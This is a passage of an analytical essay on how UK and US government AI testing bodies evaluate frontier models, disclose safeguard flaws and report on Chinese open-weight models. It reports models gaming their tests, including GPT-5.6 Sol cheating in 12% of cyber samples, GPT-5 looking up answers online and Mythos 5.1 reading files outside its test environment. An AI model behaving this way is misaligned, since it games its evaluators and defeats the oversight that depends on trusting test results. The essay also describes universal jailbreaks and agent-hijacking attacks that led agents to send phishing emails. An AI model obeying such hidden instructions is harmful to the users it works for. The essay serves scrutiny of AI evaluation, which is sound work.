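They also wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and to give the company's justification. The threat of being named was almost the only pressure available, but using it could have led the company to withhold its next model from the institute.

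The government published its reply in January 2025, after an election had brought a different party to power. According to the law firm Wiggin, ministers promised legislation to establish the institute by act of Parliament. They also said they were still working on agreements with frontier developers for access before and after release. So more than a year after Bletchley, the government still did not have all the access agreements it wanted. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament that October, again described the testing as voluntary.

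Access improved during 2024. The institute reported one pre-deployment test in May and "several" by October. In November, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the 16 included a model from OpenAI, and that officials thought developers had come forward because the institute was "world leading". It is hard to know how much the public criticism contributed. The institute's larger staff and better tests could also explain the change, as could the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI signed with its American counterpart in August.

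### A verifier and a partner

The AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that an outside evaluator could check companies' claims about their models and would be more credible because it had no conflict of interest. The institute also wanted to be a "constructive partner" to developers, for example by reporting specific attacks so that a company could strengthen its safeguards.

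The institute's roles as a partner to developers and as a verifier are mostly compatible while its findings stay private, since developers have little reason to object to free help with finding flaws. The roles conflict when the institute has something unwelcome to publish, because a partner would normally give the company time before publishing, while a verifier would want the public to know. The institute did not explain how it would choose. It wrote that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might affect national security.

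The institute was much more specific about what it needed from companies. Evaluators should have access to a model with and without its safeguards, and be able to train it further. They also needed regular technical discussions with the developer's own evaluators, including the results of the company's internal tests. In return, the institute offered secrecy, with a separate code name for each main company and each pre-deployment exercise, and access to information only for staff who needed it.

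The institute also wanted some protection from the developers. It asked them to guarantee that they would not log its tests, and it did not want to reveal its full methods even to a company it was helping.

The institute planned three levels of testing, though it called this plan an ideal it was still working towards. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Tests that needed more manual work also took one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of human users, could take several weeks. A developer that provided a model ten days before launch would therefore rule out the most thorough tests, even if it refused no requests.

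To save time, the institute designed its experiments and drafted its reports, including the headline claims it expected to make, before a model arrived. This practice, called preregistration, also helps an evaluator that depends on the goodwill of the company it is testing, because staff who have already agreed what to measure and how to present it have less room to drop an awkward result later. But outsiders could benefit from this only if they could see the original plan.

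The institute still would not certify models as safe. Its staff wrote that the science was too young and that nobody should make strong claims based on automated tests alone. The May post contained a similar warning: "Our work does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'." This caution is scientifically justified, since a failed attack may only show that the evaluators missed a better one. It also avoids a confrontation with developers, because calling a model unsafe would imply that the company should not have released it.

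### The first named models

The institute and its American counterpart soon published joint reports on named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development, and the Claude report also covered safeguards. The two bodies compared each model with other named models, including a competitor's, and called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They did not declare either model safe or advise on whether to release it.

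These reports show that evaluators with voluntary access could name a model, at least when its developer was cooperating, but not whether they could have done so over a developer's objection. Without the text of the access agreements, it is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI could have asked for changes to the reports.

There is a reasonable scientific argument for leaving names out. In May 2024, the institute used a different attack on each model. If one model complied more often than another, its safeguards might have been worse, or the attack used on it might have been better. Naming the companies would have encouraged readers to treat such differences as a ranking. In October, the institute raised the related question of how much effort to spend drawing out each model's abilities and what this meant for comparisons. A model that the evaluators knew well might look more dangerous than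 one they had received the week before.

Naming the models can also help attackers choose a target. This was not a very strong objection in May 2024, because all four models tested against jailbreaks had failed and the institute could have named them without publishing the attacks that worked. The objection would be stronger if one widely used model were much more vulnerable than the rest and its developer had not yet fixed the problem.

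The case for naming models is that people can act on the results. Customers can choose another product or ask the developer what it has changed. Independent researchers can repeat the test, which is the best check on whether the institute got it right. A company that spends more on safeguards also gets some public credit, which it wouldn't get if the results were anonymous. For models already on sale, these benefits seem to outweigh the objections, provided the evaluators explain how comparable the results are and give developers time to fix serious flaws. Even then, buyers would get only part of the information they need because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out, testing a model is different from testing the products people build with it.

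### Back to unnamed models

The AI Security Institute went back to leaving out names in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems to describe trends, and the institute's staff wrote that they did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

Combining the results let the institute make much broader claims than it could from one model. It had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested. Models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and the length of the cyber tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Between 2023 and 2025, success rates on its tests of the skills models would need to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60%, though the institute had seen no evidence of models trying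 to do this spontaneously. No developer could dismiss these findings as unfair to its product, and none had much reason to withdraw access over them.

For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. This could mean that the whole industry was improving or that one developer had worked much harder than another, and this approach leaves out the information needed to tell which. The government wrote in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that protection "still varies across companies", so differences between companies seem to explain at least some of the gap.

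A hospital could not use the report to find out which of two chatbots had the stronger safeguards, nor could a legislator deciding whether voluntary measures were enough use it to find out whether the weak models came from one careless company or from half the industry. The institute presumably had much of this information. Many of the report's graphs also show only the best-performing model at each date, which is a sensible way to show how fast the technology is moving but gives little information about the other models.

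The institute still named some models. In 2026 it published reports on individual products, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it called one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks.

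## Flaws announced after they were fixed, 2025 to 2026

Developers have sometimes published more about the flaws in their products than the government testers who found them did. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described how British and American experts had attacked the two companies' safeguards over the previous year or so. The companies had already fixed most of the flaws they described.

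The AI Security Institute published a short, four-paragraph notice a day later, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute said the work was meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems, and it referred readers to the companies' posts for further details. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, published a similar notice on 25 September, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

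Neither body listed any flaws in its notice, so the public had to rely on what the companies chose to write. Whittaker summarised the announcements for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, and all the flaws and repairs in his summary came from the companies' posts.

### What the testers found

The most specific account concerns the US centre's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the centre's staff early access so that they could learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security vulnerabilities, but at first they thought other protections would stop anyone from exploiting them. They then combined the two with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. In some circumstances,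 a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the problem within one business day.

The UK institute worked on a different part of OpenAI's defences, the safeguards against biological misuse. The work started in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for harmful requests, and switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts.

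The institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its rules, and some to train its filters further. A few of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

Anthropic asked both bodies to attack its constitutional classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. It gave them versions of its models with protection ranging from none to full, design documents, and a list of known weaknesses. The testers could also see the filters' scores, which helped them tell whether an attempt was getting closer to working. Most of the attacks disguised a harmful request so that the filters did not recognise it. One universal jailbreak, a method that works across many different harmful requests, led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards because a patch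 would not have stopped similar attacks.

Anthropic gave no repair times, and it mostly referred to "government red-teamers" without separating the British findings from the American ones. It also said that the testers had recently used an automated system to produce a jailbreak, which it was still using to improve its safeguards. So at least one of the published flaws may not have been fully fixed.

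The parties were polite about each other, and none of their four announcements mentions a disagreement or a fix that took too long. Anthropic thanked both technical teams for "rigorous testing", and OpenAI praised the US centre's innovation in combining different kinds of attack. The UK institute credited the companies with providing the access it needed. NIST mentioned President Trump's AI Action Plan before it mentioned either company, and described the centre's job as protecting American AI innovation. Xander Davies of the UK institute was more matter-of-fact in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, where he described his team's work with both companies as "finding, reporting, working together to fix a number of attacks."

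### Coordinated disclosure for safeguards

The UK institute had explained its general approach to disclosure on 2 September, ten days before the companies' posts, in a joint piece with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. *From bugs to bypasses* considered how far the methods for reporting software flaws could work for AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help. They also suggested principles for running such programmes, as Professional Security reported, and drew on the institute's experience of judging a red-teaming competition.

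The work with OpenAI and Anthropic was coordinated disclosure of this kind, since most of the repairs came before the announcements. This arrangement serves both sides well. The testers get access that ordinary attackers don't have, so they can find flaws much faster, and they get a safer product. A government body that wants to prevent attacks gains more from a repair within one business day than from publicity. The developer gets expert testing and evidence of good conduct that it can show to customers and legislators.

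AI safeguards are harder to repair than most software. A software company can often fix a vulnerability completely, but a filter that blocks one jailbreak may still miss a slightly different one. An announcement that a company has fixed a reported jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that its safeguards will block the next one.

Many software researchers also put pressure on slow companies by setting a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it. None of the September announcements mentions a deadline, and the testing bodies would find one hard to enforce while companies give them access voluntarily.

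AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argued more broadly that independent researchers often have no way to report a jailbreak, that most existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements, and that developers themselves grade the reports by opaque standards. It proposed that developers publish their grading standards and that an independent clearinghouse eventually receive and assess reports.

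Government testers already have a channel for reporting flaws to companies, but how those flaws are graded still affects how the public sees their findings. For example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that an external partner had seen its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and did not name the partner in its summary. The rating may well be right, but readers of the summary have to trust the company's judgment. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic said it was developing a shared standard for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. This would make ratings easier to compare, although the companies would still write the scale.

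The main drawback of coordinated disclosure is that the public hears about a flaw only once it can be presented as a success. OpenAI dated its work with the US centre on ChatGPT Agent to July 2025, so customers probably learned about the vulnerabilities about two months later, in a post about how well the collaboration had gone. It is unclear why customers had to wait weeks after the repair.

Flaws that a company cannot fix, or does not think worth fixing, are a bigger problem because they may never be made public. OpenAI described repairs that followed from "some" of the UK institute's reports, but did not say whether any reported flaws remained unfixed. If companies write mainly about repaired flaws, the public record will make the process look successful however many flaws remain.

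Governments also tend to present flaws as progress. In its press release on the Frontier AI Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government balanced the vulnerabilities with the claim that "huge strides are being made". UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) included both the progress and the vulnerabilities in its headline.

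### Findings inside system cards

A company normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, so government findings in a card can reach customers much sooner than the findings in the September posts did. Anthropic and OpenAI used their control over the wording differently in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, quotes the UK institute's conclusions on cyber abilities at length. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.) The only visible edits put the model's name in square brackets, perhaps to replace a code name. The institute evidently wrote the text for publication, since the text refers to results the institute had "shared" before.

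The institute's conclusions were mixed. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview, but failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and thought it was better at this than any other publicly available model the institute had tested. But Anthropic chose to print this text, and readers cannot tell whether the institute sent anything else.

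In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, the institute's findings appear in OpenAI's words. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three new models, completed the same corporate network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging AI safety research without prompting, but it did see the model try to cheat in 12% of samples from its cyber tests. In one impossible task, the model ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at the institute. (The institute reported a more serious incident from later that July itself, in *Incident Report*.)

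The passage on safeguards is much less favorable. OpenAI and the UK institute had gone through several rounds of attack and repair, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact, and some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

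OpenAI wrote that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, and that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. It was more definite about the findings of four private red-teaming organisations, writing that it had mitigated all of them before launch. So a company sometimes publishes a weakness that it has probably not eliminated. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI included the passage to be candid or because the institute insisted on it.

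The institute's success in every round appears only near the end of the very long card, where a reader could easily miss it. OpenAI began the card with the six most important things to know about the models, and this result is not among them. The item on testing describes more intensive work on safeguards than for any earlier release, and OpenAI called the safeguards its "most robust yet" in the same introduction. Someone who read only the introduction would get the wrong impression of how the government's tests had gone.

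Paraphrase can also mix a tester's finding with the company's explanation for it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found an unusually high rate of cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. OpenAI's summary of this work adds that the cheating may reflect "improved instruction following" and training for persistence. That explanation might be correct, but it comes from OpenAI rather than METR. Readers can separate the finding from the explanation because OpenAI labelled the summary as its own and linked to METR's full report. OpenAI's passages on the UK institute have no such link.

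The institute had published its own report on GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026. In it, the institute disclosed that a configuration problem had kept it from verifying OpenAI's final repairs, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company might have left out that detail. The institute does not appear to have published a similar report on GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5, so outsiders must rely mostly on the developers' cards for its findings on those models.

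A developer may also influence a tester's own report. METR (2026) began its post on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it, because METR had received sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement. SecureBio, an outside tester that studies biological risks, also published its own account, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Readers cannot tell whether the UK institute's unpublished agreements require similar approval.

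### Where are the American findings?

Transformer noticed that these cards report vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre, an overall pattern that is easy to confirm. Anthropic's card has four sections on the UK institute's tests, which cover cyber abilities, the strength of safeguards, the model's behaviour and how well others can monitor it. The US centre appears in none of the card's section headings. OpenAI credits the UK institute, and not the US centre, in its chapters on cyber abilities and safeguards.

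"Vulnerabilities" is a loose word for this material, because much of it concerns what the models can do and how they behave. The universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6 are the clearest examples of flaws in a company's protections.

OpenAI credited the American testers in 2025 with the attack on ChatGPT Agent, the most detailed finding in either company's post, so the cards shouldn't be taken as evidence that these testers are less capable. Timing may explain part of the gap for Anthropic's models, since the US centre seems to have tested them only days before the government blocked them. That could easily have been too late for a card that Anthropic published on release day.

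The developers still mention the US centre elsewhere. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists it among the organisations that have tested the company's models, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* Anthropic promised to work more closely with the US government on pre-release testing. But in its summary of cyber tests on a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again named the UK institute as the outside tester.

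### Government names as endorsement

A developer that names a government tester can benefit from the government's reputation even if the tester never approved the product. OpenAI wrote in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that work with the two bodies had "led to concrete improvements in our systems". Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, about its work with another American agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, similarly says that such partnerships make AI models "more reliable and trustworthy".

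These statements may all be true, and none is a claim that a government certified a model as safe. In the most questionable example, a September 2025 post, OpenAI reported the UK institute's "view" that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger during their work together. The institute did not repeat this judgement in its own notice, though it linked to the post and raised no objection. A system can become much stronger and still be too weak, but a casual reader might take OpenAI's sentence as approval.

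The UK institute refuses to certify models as safe, and it also warned readers about the limits of its work on GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's simulated networks lacked some real-world defences, such as people actively responding to an attack. But the institute's September 2025 notice contained no disclaimer, and neither did NIST's. Both bodies recommended the companies' posts to their readers, and could have added a one-sentence disclaimer if they were worried about appearing to endorse the products.

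The developers do not appear to have answered this objection directly, but they have given reasons for publicising the work. OpenAI argued that outside experts notice problems the company might miss, and that ongoing collaboration is more useful than a single test before release. Anthropic encouraged other developers to work with the two bodies and publish what they learned. Criticising companies for naming the testers would also seem inconsistent with criticising them for keeping government tests secret.

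OpenAI's passage on GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the companies were not just seeking an endorsement, because it discloses that the institute broke OpenAI's safeguards in every round. It is easier to suspect that motive in the September 2025 posts, which name the government and list many improvements but include almost nothing about what remained unfixed. The testing bodies could have published how many flaws they had reported and how many were still open, which would have filled this gap without revealing any attack.

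## The US centre's reports on Chinese developers

On 30 September 2025 the US centre, CAISI, published a report listing many flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with which it had no known agreement. DeepSeek's R1 model had set off a rapid rise in the use of Chinese AI that year. CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security problems and censorship might endanger national security. NIST's notice about the centre's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, published five days earlier, had listed no flaws. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously published a comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

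### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and the centre built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private.

DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download a model and run it. Ticong (2025) explained in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the centre downloaded and ran the models instead of using the company's online service. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss has public weights.

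In December 2025 CAISI published a table that includes these models' scores on eight capability benchmarks, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
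| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on all eight measures in the table, and the gap in cyber was very large. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American model most similar to it in availability, on six of the eight, and it beat Opus 4 on three. The table therefore shows that DeepSeek lags behind the best American model, but not behind American models in general.

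The cost finding compares only two models. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. This was the cost of completing the tasks, which can be high even when the price per word is low. The centre had chosen GPT-5-mini, a smaller American model, to match V3.1's performance, and it acknowledged the limits of the comparison in its report, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

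The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The centre also used a simulated environment to test agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on leading American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In one set of hijacking attempts, V3.1 sent phishing emails 48% of the time, while the leading American model sent none.

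To test political content, the centre asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The underlying rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with misleading Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

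The claim about adoption is the weakest of the four. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, V3.1 received about 25% more queries in its first four weeks than the American open-weight comparison model did in its first month.

Daily Security Review reported that the centre's researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. They also warned that scores can vary with the software around a model, the amount of text it is allowed to process, and chance.

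### The Commerce Secretary's version

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, left out these cautions in a statement that NIST placed near the top of its announcement. He said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The researchers had written that growing use of the models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

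The difference is partly one of degree, since "dominates" describes the cyber scores quite well and the knowledge scores badly. But Lutnick also changed the subject from DeepSeek to foreign AI. The centre had tested three models from one Chinese company, and those tests give no information about French models or even other Chinese ones. The hijacking results are a good reason not to let V3.1 read a company's email unsupervised, but they would be just as good a reason if the model were American. A warning about foreign AI needs further arguments about dependence on China or pressure from its government, which may be right but can't be settled by benchmark scores.

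The statement probably reached more people than the researchers' cautions. MeriTalk took its headline, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, from Lutnick. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

### Criticism and defence

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". He makes open models himself, including some with few restrictions, so he has a stake in the argument. His objections vary in quality:

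- He wrote that the centre had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. This is wrong, because gpt-oss was in the comparison, but he is right that Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models were not.
- He complained that nobody outside could reproduce the private benchmarks. That is true of those benchmarks, though much of the evaluation used public ones.
- He pointed out that the centre had looked for Chinese political bias and not for American bias, which is a fair description of the test.
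- He thought the report blurred the risk of using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, with the risk of running a downloaded model, which need not send data anywhere. The centre's experiments do not measure the first risk at all.

Hartford also stressed that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spying in the weights. He attributed the jailbreak results to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. That may well be the cause, but a business that deploys the model faces the same risk either way.

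Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, defended the evaluation to Axios as confirmation that Chinese models were "easier to subvert, more likely to push CCP narratives, and are spreading fast." The claim about CCP narratives has the best independent support. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty. All six Chinese models failed, and R1 got none of ten questions right in either Chinese or English. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared requests based on harmless political claims with requests based on factual claims critical of China. DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of the first kind and 18% of the second. This was the largest drop among 19 models, ten of which dropped by less than 10 points.

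However, R1's answers may depend on how someone runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics differed significantly from those of a mostly Western set of models, but that the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference. This casts doubt on Ticong's inference that the censorship must be inside the model because the centre ran the weights itself. The two tests used different questions and settings, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a customer should test the version it plans to use.

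### Later reports

The centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. In December it reported that the model was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Party's talking points, compared with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The centre had added questions since September and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly. People downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking far less in the first month than DeepSeek R1 or gpt-oss.

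CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, reads more like a laboratory report than the previous autumn's announcement did. It has no quotation from the commerce secretary and no section on political content. It also reversed the earlier finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

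DeepSeek had also published its own results, which put V4 Pro roughly level with American models released two months earlier. The centre's results put it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. To combine its benchmarks into one number, the centre treated models like students and tasks like exam questions, using the results to estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The estimated chance of success is then 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). The centre gave each of five subject areas equal weight and put the models on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

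A gap like this depends a lot on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro came within six points of GPT-5.5 on GPQA and three mathematics tests, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages. Private questions are useful because DeepSeek could not have trained its model on them, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the result. The centre committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand to address the suspicion of cherry-picking. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to make sure it was running the model properly.

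CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most balanced of the reports. The centre judged the Beijing company's model "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests even when the testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The centre cautioned that Z.ai's own online service might behave differently from the copy it had downloaded.

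Later in July the American and British bodies jointly examined Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On a benchmark of 41 real software flaws, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The two bodies called their results preliminary and repeated the UK institute's usual caution about simulated networks.

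In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing model assessments. Both July reports appeared after that, so either the halt did not cover Chinese models or someone made exceptions.

### How the centre writes about its American partners

The centre has named American developers in unflattering contexts. In an article on cheating in tests of AI agents, CAISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks three times by finding the answer online and that o3 had done so once. It found no such cases for the two DeepSeek models it checked. The article was mainly about how to design better tests.

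Hijacking allows a closer comparison because the centre has studied it in both American and Chinese models. When CAISI introduced its tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it mentioned earlier research that had found the model among the best at resisting these attacks, and it presented the tests as a way to improve evaluations. When CAISI returned to the subject in 2026, it cited DeepSeek's models as more vulnerable than leading American ones. OpenAI itself published the centre's attack on ChatGPT Agent, after fixing the flaw. DeepSeek's hijacking rates appeared in a government press release, and NIST did not mention giving the company time to fix the problem.

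The reports on Chinese models also include many scores for American models, some of them poor. For its capability tests of GLM-5.2, the centre used versions of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. The developers presumably provided these versions, so the centre can still publish at least some results about a partner's model when the partner has given it access. But the American models in these reports mostly serve as the standard that the Chinese models fail to reach, which few companies would object to.

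### Why the centre can be blunter about Chinese models

Open weights make the biggest practical difference. Once the centre has a copy of a model, the developer can't withdraw it or object to the testing schedule, and the centre can publish a harsh report without endangering its access to the next model, as long as the company keeps releasing weights. The argument for delaying publication until a flaw is fixed is also weaker, since the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also completely remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so attackers learn less from a published jailbreak than they would if the product were closed. However, the centre gets no design documents or technical meetings with the developer, like those OpenAI and Anthropic provided.

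Anyone willing to pay for an online service can test a public model and publish the results, even if its weights aren't open. Open weights mainly allow more thorough testing. The two bodies released their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but they ran only a narrow set of tests because of how the model was hosted.

The centre's mandate is a better explanation than open weights for which companies it chooses to examine. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems among the centre's current tasks, but does not mention looking for backdoors in American systems. Open weights do not explain the choice, because OpenAI's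 gpt-oss has them too and its cyber scores were well below GPT-5's, yet the September announcement used it only as a reference model for judging DeepSeek.

A secrecy agreement could produce the same pattern, and the published cases don't show how much of it is due to such agreements and how much to the mandate. All the Chinese companies in these reports fall under the mandate, and none has a known agreement with the centre. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the American references in September 2025, both had agreements. Evaluating a model from a company that is neither Chinese nor a partner, such as Mistral, would help tell the two explanations apart.

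Another possible explanation is that the Chinese models did worse, which is largely true of DeepSeek in 2025. Independent research also supports the finding on political content. But poor results cannot explain why the centre left OpenAI to describe the attack on ChatGPT Agent. They also cannot fully explain the tone of the September announcement, because the centre later described V4 Pro much more calmly while still placing it eight months behind the American frontier. By then Lutnick's statement and the talk of dominance were gone, although the mandate still covered DeepSeek and its weights were still public. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* likewise reported both that the model was far behind the leading American models and that it had set a new record among open-weight models.

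## The UK institute's reports on named models in 2026

In 2026 the UK institute published unflattering results about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under their real names, after leaving names out of its combined results in May 2024 and December 2025. It did so even though it needs both companies to give it early access, whereas the US centre could download DeepSeek's models without asking. The UK institute's April report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mostly supported what the company had said about the model. Reports in July and September were less favourable and described models breaking the rules of their tests.

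### A company's claim about Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it suggested that the model was too good at hacking for public release. It also launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to "secure the world's most critical software", according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The warning may have been sincere, but it was also good publicity. The UK institute was one of the few outsiders that could check it, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model.

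AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, some much harder than those of 2024. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The second test, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

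The averages are probably better evidence than the three complete attacks. Each model had ten attempts, and if the two were equally good, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that all three successes came from Mythos Preview.

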